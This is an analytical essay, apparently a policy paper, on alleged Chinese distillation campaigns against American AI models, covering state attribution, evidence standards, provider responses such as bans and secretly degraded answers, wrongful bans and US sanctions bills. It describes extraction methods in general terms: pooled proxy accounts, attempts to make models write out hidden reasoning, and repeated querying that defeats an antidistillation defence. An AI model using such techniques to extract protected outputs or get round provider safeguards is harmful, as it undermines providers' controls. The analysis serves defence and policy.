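American officials have accused companies much more clearly than they have accused the Chinese state, but press coverage often blurs the difference. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. The headlines of PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) replaced those entities with "China".

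In their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. In September, CyberScoop paraphrased this as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, which would make distillation a government programme.

The agencies' only claim about the government itself is that China's AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". If they are right and Beijing chose not to act, the campaigns would be "state-ignored" on Healey's spectrum.

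The agencies don't say when the government became aware, and the timing matters a great deal. American providers accused the companies publicly in February, and the Chinese embassy responded to the White House memo in April. By then Beijing certainly knew about the accusations, but it may not have known whether they were true. Knowledge of particular campaigns in late 2024, before any of this was public, would suggest much closer contact between the government and the laboratories.

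Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis in the American intelligence community, assigns "likely" a probability of 55–80%. The advisory uses the word in its summary and when it introduces the attribution, without defining it in either place. The NSA and part of the FBI belong to the intelligence community and may have had this scale in mind. But CISA does not belong to it, and the advisory is a warning to industry rather than an intelligence assessment, so the scale may not apply.

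If it does apply, there is a 20–45% chance that the government was unaware. The probability of direction must be lower than the probability of awareness, or at most equal to it, because a government cannot direct a campaign it doesn't know about:

P(direction) = P(awareness) × P(direction | awareness)

Suppose that governments direct one in ten of the campaigns of this kind that they know about. The probability of direction would then be between 5.5% and 8%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody has published an estimate, but a reader who takes "likely aware" to mean "likely directed" is in effect assuming that governments direct every such campaign they know about.

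The agencies have used stronger language about other operations. In August 2025, CISA joined the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners in attributing intrusions into networks worldwide to Chinese "state-sponsored" actors. The absence of that term from the distillation advisory may mean that the agencies didn't think the evidence supported it. This inference is reasonable but not strong, since officials may also choose mild wording for diplomatic reasons, and the advisory appeared in the month when Trump and Xi were due to meet.

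The Chinese embassy called the White House memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to contain its AI development, Tom's Hardware reports. The denials are little evidence either way, because a government would probably issue them whether it had ordered the campaigns, tolerated them or believed its companies innocent. They mean, however, that China has not adopted the conduct under Article 11. Retaliating against sanctions would not amount to adoption either, since a government can protect its companies without accepting responsibility for what they did.

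### How a state programme might differ

Without direct evidence, an investigator can ask what a state programme would do differently from a company trying to catch up with its rivals. The expectations in the two columns below come from reasoning, not from findings in past cases. The last column shows whether published accounts contain the sign expected of a state programme. "Not observed" means they cover the subject but describe no such sign, and "unknown" means they give too little detail to judge.

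| | Expected of a commercial rival | Expected of a state programme | What published accounts describe | State sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Abilities that sell, such as coding and customer service | Abilities an agency needs even if they have no market, such as weapons design | Mostly coding, reasoning and agents; Zhipu also sought cyber skills | Not observed |
| Timing | Bursts before product launches | Work that follows official deadlines, whatever the product schedule | MiniMax's traffic fitted its product roadmap; Zhipu's cyber campaign preceded a release | Not observed |
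| Budget | A search for cheap access; collection stops when it costs more than it is worth | State money, even for work that loses money | Shared subscriptions and cheap resellers, but no record of where the money came from | Unknown |
| Persistence | Easier targets replace hard ones | Repeated attempts on a particular target despite the cost | Alibaba continued after a ban; Zhipu gave up on Fable | Not observed |
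| Sharing between competing firms | Rivals guard their data, though they may use the same suppliers | Rivals divide the work or pool the answers | Shared proxy services, but separate collection of similar data | Not observed |
| End users | Any customer, including state bodies | State bodies, perhaps before the public or instead of it | State bodies and the public both use the models | Observed, but also expected of a commercial rival |

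Targets reveal much more about state direction in espionage than in distillation. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who went after Ukrainian ministries, embassies, defence bodies and makers of military drones. Anthropic considers the choice of victims consistent with espionage linked to the Russian state, and it is hard to see which private business would want to target all of them. The abilities on the US agencies' lists, by contrast, are features of a consumer product. The agencies say that DeepSeek sought help with legal work, creative writing and question answering, and that Alibaba wanted better customer-service dialogue and character creation.

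The duplicated work also looks more like competition than central planning. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu each built their own way to extract reasoning from Claude's Opus models. A ministry in charge of all four could have had one collect the traces and share them with the others, which would have cost less and exposed fewer accounts. But governments sometimes fund rival teams on purpose, and an American provider would not see the laboratories exchanging files afterwards.

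Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same technique to turn Claude's thinking signatures back into text. A government could have passed the technique from one company to the other, but it could also have spread through an engineer who changed jobs, a reseller that served both, or a forum post. Companies could also share proxies without state direction, because resellers take any customer who pays.

A campaign with no state pattern may still be state-directed, because a government that works through commercial laboratories may let them follow their own schedules and sell the results. If an investigator expects to find no unusual targets or timing in 90% of commercial campaigns and 60% of state-directed ones, finding none favours the commercial explanation by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The ratios for the four rows marked "not observed" can't simply be multiplied together, because a single decision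 to let the laboratories run the work as a business could explain all four.

### Cyber skills and military users

Zhipu's case comes closest to what one might expect of a state programme. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu used public collections of software vulnerabilities to write "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a test system. Anthropic says Zhipu then collected another American laboratory's answers to these exercises and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those answers.

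An intelligence agency would want a model with these skills, and the US Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 over alleged support for China's military modernisation. But security companies would also pay for these skills, which help people find and repair weaknesses as well as exploit them. Capture-the-flag exercises are also a common way to measure models, so a laboratory about to launch one has a reason to do well at them. The timing before a release and Zhipu's switch from Fable to less protected models both fit a company working to a product schedule. An agency in a hurry might have made the same switch, so the evidence fits both explanations.

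It would be more telling if Zhipu had collected exercises for skills that its public model lacks. The investigator could compare the subjects of the exercises with what GLM 5.3 can do. A large gap might mean that the answers were used somewhere else, but Zhipu might also have removed dangerous abilities before release or found the data useless.

The other suggestive case involves a user whom Anthropic judges likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The user gave what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi surveillance data about one individual and asked whether that individual was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities. Moonshot was relaying the requests to Claude, so the data went to an American company.

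At most, this shows that someone connected with the military used Kimi. The user was a customer who had not written Moonshot's relay software and, as far as anyone has reported, did not know it existed. If anything, the incident is evidence that the military did not direct the relay, because officers who knew how it worked would have had good reason to exempt their own side to keep surveillance data from Anthropic. A different part of the state could still have directed Moonshot without knowing about the relay or telling the military.

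DeepSeek's alleged relay shows even more clearly that having a military user does not prove a military directed the campaign. The relay's users included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau and an IT operator working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry. If a military user were sufficient proof, the Russian user would imply that Moscow was directing DeepSeek.

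State use of the finished models is common enough to need no special explanation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, says that Chinese state bodies have a documented record of using and studying DeepSeek and Qwen models. It finds only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The known government uses of DeepSeek mostly date from 2025 and 2026, after its R1 model had come close to the American frontier. This timing is what one would expect if officials had adopted an already successful product. SCSP also cautions that its diagram of the route from an American model to a state system illustrates a mechanism and does not trace a chain for every model.

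A rough calculation shows that having a state customer is only weak evidence of state direction. Suppose the investigator initially puts the probability of direction at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that 90% of state-directed laboratories and 60% of independent ones have state customers. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the odds to 1 to 6 and the probability to about 14%. In a country where nearly every successful laboratory sells to the government, the ratio would be closer to one and the probability would hardly change.

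### Evidence from outside the logs

Proof that a state directed the campaign would have to connect an official's decision to the collection of the model's answers. The clearest document would be an official's order to a laboratory to collect answers from a named American model. The government documents that Reuters reviewed are much weaker evidence, because they encourage distillation in industry but do not tell anyone to distil American models. They also do not show that Beijing encouraged covert distillation, since a company can follow the advice by distilling its own model or an open one.

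What a contract shows about the state's role depends on what the state paid for. If a police bureau buys a finished chatbot, it is a customer. A contract that pays a laboratory to deliver a million of Claude's reasoning traces by a certain date would show that the state had commissioned the collection. A contract for a model "equivalent to Claude" would fall between these cases and leave the same doubt as the order to match the best American coding model.

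General subsidies, cheap electricity and investment by a city government would count as support, which is not enough to show state direction under *Nicaragua*. The evidence would be much stronger if a ministry paid for the proxy accounts or renewed the laboratory's grant only on condition that it kept extracting answers.

Personnel records could show who made the decisions. If an intelligence officer chose the targets and approved each new pool of accounts, the state would be controlling the operation. Employing former officials or Communist Party members would show very little, because many Chinese companies do. An investigator would need minutes, messages or witnesses to find out what these people did.

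Intercepted orders would be the most direct evidence, but outsiders could rarely check them. Publishing an intercept may reveal how the government obtained it, but if the government keeps it secret, everyone else has to trust its reading. Chen and colleagues found no state whose published legal position requires a public attribution to disclose the evidence. The Chinese lawyers in the group warn that withholding evidence makes false accusations more likely.

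The two sides also disagree about evidence that a government obtains illegally, for example by breaking into a ministry's network. The Chinese lawyers think it should not be the basis for a public attribution. The European lawyers think a state may still rely on it, provided the attribution is correct and the state accepts responsibility for how it got the evidence. An intercepted order to distil Claude could therefore persuade Washington, but Beijing could still object on legal grounds to its use.

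The proof needed also depends on the gravity of the charge and the severity of the response. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied the same standard to attribution. Copying a model is far less grave than genocide, so a court would probably accept weaker evidence. There is no agreed standard outside court, though Chen and colleagues describe a prevailing view that a more severe response calls for stronger proof.

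### Whether the distinction makes sense in China

Some people would say that anyone looking for orders misunderstands how China works. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Communist Party has branches inside many private companies. A laboratory may know what officials want without being told. On this view, if the state can obtain a company's models and data whenever it asks, whether the state ordered the distillation makes little difference.

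When the risk is that a state might use a distilled model, the government's access to the model matters more than who started the campaign. This applies to a foreign defence ministry assessing whether the PLA could use the model, and to officials estimating how much damage a leak of capabilities might do. A developer's formal independence gives little protection if the government can simply ask for the model.

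It is much weaker as an argument about responsibility. The words "in fact" in Article 8 mean that a state's legal power to give an order is not enough if it never gave one. The US president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put government orders first, but that doesn't turn everything those companies make into a government project. Effective control also requires the state to exercise control over the operation, and the ability to stop it is only part of that.

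The intelligence law also doesn't help distinguish state-directed campaigns from others, because it applies to every company in China, including those that distil openly, covertly or not at all. It can raise an investigator's starting estimate of the probability of state direction, because a government with strong powers over companies has more opportunity to use them. Someone who thinks Beijing uses these powers constantly could reasonably start at 30% where someone else starts at 5%. Both would still need evidence about the particular campaign to go much higher.

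Unspoken pressure is the hardest case to judge. If officials hinted that they expected laboratories to catch up, and rewarded those that did, there might be no order to find. On Healey's spectrum this would be encouragement, or coordination if the officials suggested methods. The government would deserve some blame, but calling this direction would fail to distinguish it from the more serious case in which a ministry planned the campaign.

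### A duty to prevent distillation

An international agreement could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring each state to stop any covert distillation that it knows its companies are carrying out. A complaining state would then have to show that a company under the other state's authority had run a campaign, that the other state knew, and that it failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. The complaining state would not have to prove that anyone had ordered the campaign.

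A state can be responsible for failing to prevent an act without being directly responsible for it. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, as Morgan-Foster and Savoie report, the court found that Serbia was not directly responsible for the killings at Srebrenica but had violated the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent them. The court could find this violation because the convention contains a duty to prevent genocide. No treaty contains a comparable duty for distillation, so the parties would have to write one.

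The European and Chinese lawyers who wrote with Chen disagree about what general law already requires of states. The Europeans believe that a state has to stop a wrongful cyber operation that comes from or passes through its infrastructure, at least once the operation is under way. The Chinese lawyers stress a 2015 United Nations report, which says that an operation's origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. Both could be right, because a state can have a duty to stop something it didn't do. It is also doubtful whether sending prompts to a commercial service under a false name is a "wrongful cyber operation". An express clause would settle this by defining what the parties have to prevent.

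Such a clause could work through formal notices. Suppose Washington sends Beijing the dates, network addresses and account records of a campaign it attributes to a Chinese laboratory, and the agreement gives Beijing 30 days to investigate and reply. If Beijing does nothing and the campaign continues for another three months, Washington can point to the notice and the later traffic. Nobody has to estimate how likely it is that Beijing knew, because it received the notice.

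The notice would still have to be accurate about the campaign and the company, and a mistake could seriously harm whoever it named. A university group that had run a large benchmark might face investigation by its own government because of a foreign company's accusation. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring enough evidence for the accused to respond, but providers would be reluctant to reveal how they detect campaigns. A neutral body could examine the records confidentially and tell both governments whether the evidence justifies an investigation.

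A government could also investigate superficially, questioning a laboratory for an afternoon and reporting that it had found nothing. The agreement would therefore have to define what a reasonable investigation includes, such as preserving the laboratory's training files and letting inspectors see them. If Moonshot complained that an American company was covertly distilling a closed Chinese model, the US government would have the same duty to investigate the company and open its files to inspectors.

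## Choosing a response when the evidence is uncertain

A provider that suspects an account can ban it, ignore it, or do something in between, such as having an employee read the records, asking the customer a question, or slowing the account down while it learns more. How sure the provider needs to be before acting depends on how badly the response would hurt an innocent customer and how much a real campaign would extract if the provider did nothing.

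### How sure a provider needs to be

Let p be the probability that the account belongs to a campaign. Let C_fp be the cost of acting against a legitimate customer, and C_fn the cost of failing to act against a campaign. A provider that acts expects to lose (1 − p) × C_fp, and one that does nothing expects to lose p × C_fn. Acting is better when the second loss is larger, which means when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

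Suppose that wrongly banning a customer does nine times as much harm as missing a campaign. A ban is then justified only if the probability that the customer is running a campaign is above 90%. If questioning an innocent customer does a tenth as much harm as missing a campaign, a question is justified above about 9% (0.1/1.1). In the earlier example, 14% of flags were right after one test and 77% after a further marker. Both figures are high enough to justify questioning the customer but too low to justify a ban.

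The table applies the same rule to eight responses, from the least to the most harmful. The harm values are invented, so the order of the responses matters more than the exact numbers.

| Response | What an innocent customer loses | Assumed cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Some privacy, because an employee reads the prompts | 0.01 | 1% |
| Question to the customer | An hour's work and some goodwill | 0.1 | 9% |
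| Identity check | Time and personal data; access, if the documents are missing | 0.25 | 20% |
| Rate limit | Speed, and perhaps a deadline | 0.5 | 33% |
| Altered or weaker answers | Reliable results, possibly without knowing it | 3 | 75% |
| Ban | The service and any software that depends on it | 9 | 90% |
| Public accusation | Reputation, customers and investors | 30 | 97% |
| Sanctions | Suppliers and foreign business | 99 | 99% |

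The table sets the harm from missing a campaign at 1 throughout, but the value depends on who is deciding. A government that fears for national security may set it much higher. If it were set at 33, the threshold for sanctions would fall to 75%.

The provider suffers from a missed campaign, but the customer suffers most of the damage from a wrongful ban and can recover little of it under the contract. If the provider counts only the lost subscription, and treats that as half as bad as a missed campaign, it will ban anyone who is more than 33% likely to belong to a campaign. A company following its own interests could therefore ban customers far too readily even if its calculations are correct.

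The rule also assumes that the response prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share e, the threshold rises to C_fp / (C_fp + e × C_fn). For example, a ban that an operator evades within hours by switching to spare accounts might prevent only a tenth of the loss, which would raise the threshold to 99%.

Questioning a customer prevents nothing by itself, but the provider can learn from the response. Suppose the provider writes to the owners of all 350 flagged accounts in the earlier example, of which 50 belong to a campaign. Nine in ten legitimate customers give an answer that the provider can check, such as the name of a published benchmark, but only one in five campaign accounts do. That leaves 40 campaign accounts and 30 legitimate ones without a good answer, so the probability that each of these accounts belongs to the campaign rises from 14% to 57%. According to the table's figures,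 this would justify a rate limit but still not a ban.

Per-account rate limits would hardly have slowed Xiaomi's alleged campaign, which sent about 13 requests a day from each account, but they could stop a retailer's labelling job halfway. Rate limits work better on a group of accounts that the provider has already linked.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions to American providers, one of which is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". According to Help Net Security, the provider could limit the depth of the model's reasoning, reach a correct answer by a different route or make the style inconsistent. It could also send a suspect's requests to a less capable model without telling the suspect. SecureWorld explains that the change is kept secret because an operator who knew about it could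 find a way around it.

A distiller who receives secretly degraded answers pays for them, trains a student model on them and may discover only afterwards that the model has learned little. But the agencies also say that the campaigns use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", and a large operation can afford to check the quality of what it buys. A doctoral student with one account probably has nothing to compare her answers with, so she may take longer than a large operation to notice the degradation.

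Suppose she is measuring how often a leading model makes mistakes in proofs, and her repetitive prompts set off a detector. The provider quietly sends her requests to a weaker model. She finds a high error rate and publishes it under the leading model's name, and other researchers build on the result. A ban would have delayed her by some weeks. Because she doesn't know her data is spoiled, she can't repeat the experiment or appeal. The table's assumed value of 3 for this harm is much too low in her case. If the true value is 9 or more, the provider needs to be at least as certain before altering her answers as before banning her.

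The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that the agencies are advising companies to degrade service for people against whom nothing has been proven. Degrading service without telling customers also makes it harder for a provider to discover its own mistakes. Customers who don't know their service was degraded won't complain, so the measured false-positive rate could be close to zero no matter how many customers the provider wrongly flagged.

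The agencies want providers to inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. As SecureWorld notes, this requires providers to distinguish these people from distillers, which is the original problem. If providers could do so reliably, they would rarely have flagged researchers in the first place.

Anthropic had already tried silent safeguards and abandoned them three months before the advisory. In June 2026 it released its Fable 5 model with some protections that users could not see, though accounts differ on what these covered. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) says they altered answers to suspected distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says they covered requests about developing leading language models, and that Anthropic already moved suspected distillers openly to an older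 model. The second account is more specific, but under either account, researchers complained that hidden changes could distort their work.

Anthropic apologised. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it said that invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives, because it could aim them more narrowly than visible ones, which have to withstand probing. It nonetheless called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would be told why.

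A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* said that the change brought many more false positives, and that Claude had moved him to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a published paper. He added that the work was good enough that he would not have noticed the switch without being told. This is one person's experience, but researchers worry about the same situation. Under the cost rule, many visible mistakes can still do less harm than a few invisible ones, because a customer who sees the notice can discard the answer or use another model.

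A provider can also avoid having to decide who is a distiller by changing its service for everybody. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which makes hidden reasoning harder to extract by stopping customers from rewriting the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic warns that some legitimate software, such as programs that shorten long conversations, may need adjustment. That is a drawback, but Anthropic announced the change and published instructions, so developers can deal with it.

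### How well altered answers work

Whether altering answers is worth the harm depends on how much it hinders the distiller, and published figures on this can mislead. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim that a defense works means little unless it specifies the attacker. They describe an attacker by how many requests it can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the provider's interface allows it to do.

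Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from them. Its developers assumed an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Against that attacker, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. When Libon and colleagues allowed the attacker more requests for the same prompts, the student's accuracy loss shrank to a few percent at the milder settings. Changing a single feature of the interface restored almost all of the student's accuracy at every setting where the teacher remained reasonably accurate.

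The defence makes the teacher's answers worse for everyone, so an honest customer who needs a correct answer has to ask again. In one comparison, Libon and colleagues gave the attacker only as many requests as such a customer would need. Those requests were enough to undo nearly all of the protection at the defence's stronger settings.

The experiments tested one defence, on school-level math, with small models. The results don't apply to a provider that routes suspected distillers to a weaker model, since querying that model more often won't reveal what the stronger one can do. Routing probably hinders a distiller more than subtle changes of wording do, but the weaker model also gives worse answers to a wrongly flagged customer.

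Under the cost rule, the threshold for altering answers depends on the attacker's ability. With the table's cost of 3, the threshold is a probability of 77% if altered answers prevent 90% of the loss. If a capable operator can recover most of what the provider tried to withhold, so that altered answers prevent only 10% of the loss, the threshold is 97%. Libon and colleagues think an overrated defence can be worse than none, because a provider that trusts it may stop looking for a better one. The same caution applies to Anthropic's claim, reported by Zhou, that its new measures cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90–99%.

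### Slowing accounts at random

Khilar proposes a response that also produces evidence. The provider slows down a flagged group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. Homework deadlines and new trends can coincide with those weeks only by chance.

In Khilar's simulation the provider decided separately for each of 12 weeks, with equal chances, whether to slow the group. There had to be at least one week of each kind, which leaves 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 possible schedules. The test measures how much more the watched accounts send when the provider slows the flagged ones, either in the same week or the next. It then asks how unusual that difference is:

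p-value = (number of schedules that would give a difference at least as large) / 4,094

If the watched accounts are unrelated to the flagged ones, the real schedule is no more likely than any other to produce a large difference. In 120 runs where the watched accounts did not react, the test gave one false alarm at the 1% level, about as many as expected. When the flagged group contained about half of a campaign's accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to the other half. Campaigns that did not move their work lost 40% of their output.

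Khilar then ran the test on a legitimate team of 20 accounts whose software has failover, which moves jobs elsewhere when one account slows down. With half the team flagged, the test was positive in 82–98% of runs. If the test catches every campaign that moves its work, a positive result favors a campaign over such a team by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02 to 1.22. A provider that was 77% sure it faced a campaign, and whose only remaining innocent explanation was a team with failover, would be at most 80% sure after a positive result.

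The test also takes twelve weeks, which is long enough to train a student model. In populations of 5,000 to about 7,500 accounts, Khilar estimates that the provider would slow 16–42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. The test may still help a provider that knows few of its honest customers use failover, a share only the provider can measure.

### Three customers

The following customers are invented, and each begins with an alarm that is right 14% of the time.

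A start-up in Berlin tests every new model on a published set of math problems. It spreads the work over ten accounts to finish sooner, and Khilar's monitor raised an alarm on most runs of this kind. The accounts share a template, their timing and a payment card. One script and one payer explain all three markers, so the provider shouldn't count them separately. An employee then finds that the accounts carry the company's name, that the questions match the published test and that the requests stopped after the last question. If such a record is 20 times as common among benchmark teams as among campaigns, the odds of a campaign fall from 1:6 to 1:120, or less than 1%, and the provider has no need to ask about state direction. It may want to tell the start-up to stop splitting its work if this gets around usage limits. If the provider had silently switched the start-up to a weaker model, the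 test would have produced poor scores, and the start-up might have bought from a competitor as a result.

The second customer is a mathematics group at a public university in Canada. It collects 20,000 worked solutions over two weeks, from three accounts in the researchers' own names, to train a small model that it will publish. The alarm and the requests for full reasoning are signs that somebody is building training data, and the group confirms this on its website. The provider also knows who the customer is. It is still unsure whether the terms allow the project, and analyzing more traffic will not resolve that.

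The government pays the researchers' salaries, but no official has told them to collect the answers, so the project is state-funded but not state-directed. The provider should ask what the model is for and who will receive the data, then give or refuse permission in writing. A ban would be premature even if the provider thinks there is a 50% chance that the project breaks the terms, because the group can stop when asked. Secretly altering the answers would do the most damage here, because the group would publish flawed solutions in good faith and any model trained on them would inherit the flaws.

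The third customer is a hidden group with 400 accounts in unrelated personal names. The accounts use disposable email addresses and virtual cards, and all send the same prompt. If this pattern of false identities is 20 times as common among campaigns as among other flagged customers, the probability of a campaign rises from 14% to 77%. The accounts could still belong to a reseller, or to a company in China that only wants a coding assistant. The provider asks for proof of identity, and almost nobody supplies it. This adds little evidence of a campaign, because a reseller or such a company would not supply it either.

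The provider then finds thousands of attempts to make the model write out its hidden reasoning. If such attempts are 30 times as common in distillation campaigns as in ordinary use, and independent of the false identities, the probability of a campaign reaches 99% and a ban is justified. The provider should still check whether a reseller's other customers share the accounts. It doesn't yet know who the operator is. A laboratory engineer's name appears in one account's metadata, but he may only have written code that someone else copied. This evidence justifies a confidential report to other providers that states the uncertainty, but not naming the laboratory in public. The records contain no evidence about whether a government gave the order.

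### Wrongful bans and appeals

The best-documented wrongful ban shows what such a mistake does to a company, though no report links it to distillation. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina. Employees lost access to important workflows and data, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. In the notice, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation*, Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy but did not say which rule Belo had broken. Anthropic later restored the accounts and called the suspension a false positive.

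According to the notice, Anthropic also reviewed the signals after its automated systems detected them. A review therefore doesn't guarantee much unless the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the detector's result.

Belo's only way to appeal was a web form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that many other users said they had been filling in the same form for months without success. Belo's chief technology officer had complained on X, which may have helped, but a student with the same problem would attract less attention.

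An anonymous employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, describes a similar case in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. He says about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails. Each email invited its recipient to appeal personally, so he first searched his own recent activity for a cause. The colleagues realised that the ban covered the whole organisation only when they compared notes. The cause is unknown, and nobody has confirmed the account independently. In *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user said that a suspension from early March was still in force on 20 April despite several appeals.

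These complaints show what an appeal needs, but not how common wrongful bans are, since people whose bans were correct also complain and satisfied customers don't post. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* tells banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and gives no deadline for a reply. When a provider judges accounts as a group, it should let the organisation appeal as a group. It should also name the rule it thinks the customer broke, so that a research team accused of building training data can send its benchmark script instead of guessing what "violations" means. The provider can name the rule without revealing which marker flagged the team.

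Some enforcement measures penalize customers without banning them, which leaves no ban to appeal. Zhou reports that Anthropic now gradually reduces the quotas of suspected distillers and charges for certain malicious requests even when they return nothing usable. A wrongly flagged customer would have to pay those charges. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures, which have included tens of thousands of bans, may disrupt legitimate users.

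Researchers could prevent some mistakes by registering a project in advance, listing the accounts they will use, the dates, the subject and the approximate number of requests. A provider would also know whom to inform, as the agencies recommend, when it changes a model's answers. But operators could abuse registration, as they have reportedly abused Anthropic's programmes for students and researchers, so it should protect only the declared work. A group that registers 20,000 math problems and then sends two million coding tasks should get the same scrutiny as anyone else. Providers should still ask unregistered researchers about their work before banning them, since many won't know the scheme exists.

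### Judging customers by nationality

A Chinese name or prompts in Chinese would probably be a poor marker of a campaign account, even though all the companies that the American agencies accuse are Chinese. Suppose that 80% of campaign accounts and 5% of legitimate ones show such a sign, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. Among 100,000 accounts with 50 in a campaign, the sign would pick out 40 campaign accounts and about 5,000 belonging to innocent customers, so fewer than one in a hundred of the accounts it picked out would be part of the campaign.

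The sign is also easy to hide. Most accounts in Moonshot's alleged relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and operators who invent identities can choose any name. The people who still show the sign are those with no reason to hide it, such as a Chinese doctoral student in Toronto. If the provider investigates these customers more closely than others, more of the campaigns it finds will come from them, and the sign will seem more reliable than it is.

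The access rules depend on a customer's location and ownership, not nationality. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Checking where a customer is based or who owns a company enforces that rule, and a customer who fails the check may lose access even without having distilled anything. The rule doesn't apply to the student in Toronto, whatever her nationality. Treating her nationality as evidence would put her under suspicion for something she can't change and that the terms don't forbid.

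### Where US sanctions proposals stand

The US government has proposed much more than it has enacted. In April 2026, ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reported that the administration was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable and planned to share information with American companies. That month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the draft would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctioning them through the Commerce Department's blacklist or the president's emergency economic powers. A report by the House committee on China recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

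The bill does not appear to have become law. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student opinion article from mid-November, was still calling for Congress to pass it and for sanctions on the laboratories. As of mid-October, the US government had not listed anyone over distillation. Zhou reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has suggested that companies' own technical defences could reduce the need for government intervention.

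Since July, the administration has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology while defending open-weight models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) says this distinction could support measures against Chinese firms without broad restrictions on open models. Such measures would need evidence about each company. The legal test for the Entity List, "reasonable cause to believe", requires much less certainty than the table's 99%, so a listing could be lawful but still a poor decision if the company turned out to be innocent. A company can take legal action, as eWeek reports Alibaba has done over its separate designation as a Chinese military company, but it may already have lost customers by then.

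Two proposals that Zhou describes would restrict what the government buys, without requiring proof of distillation. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would stop the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would also cover models "substantially derived" from theirs, including by distillation. That might include Inkling, the American model whose developer openly used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, depending on how much derivation counts as substantial.

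The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill from late October, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with industry on defining distillation attacks and writing voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. Johnson (2026) first reported the bill in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the bill also names China, Russia and Cuba, and that it has gone to the House science committee. A definition based on the number of requests would cover the start-up in Berlin and the mathematicians in Canada, while one that required both false identities and the collection of training data would cover only the hidden group.
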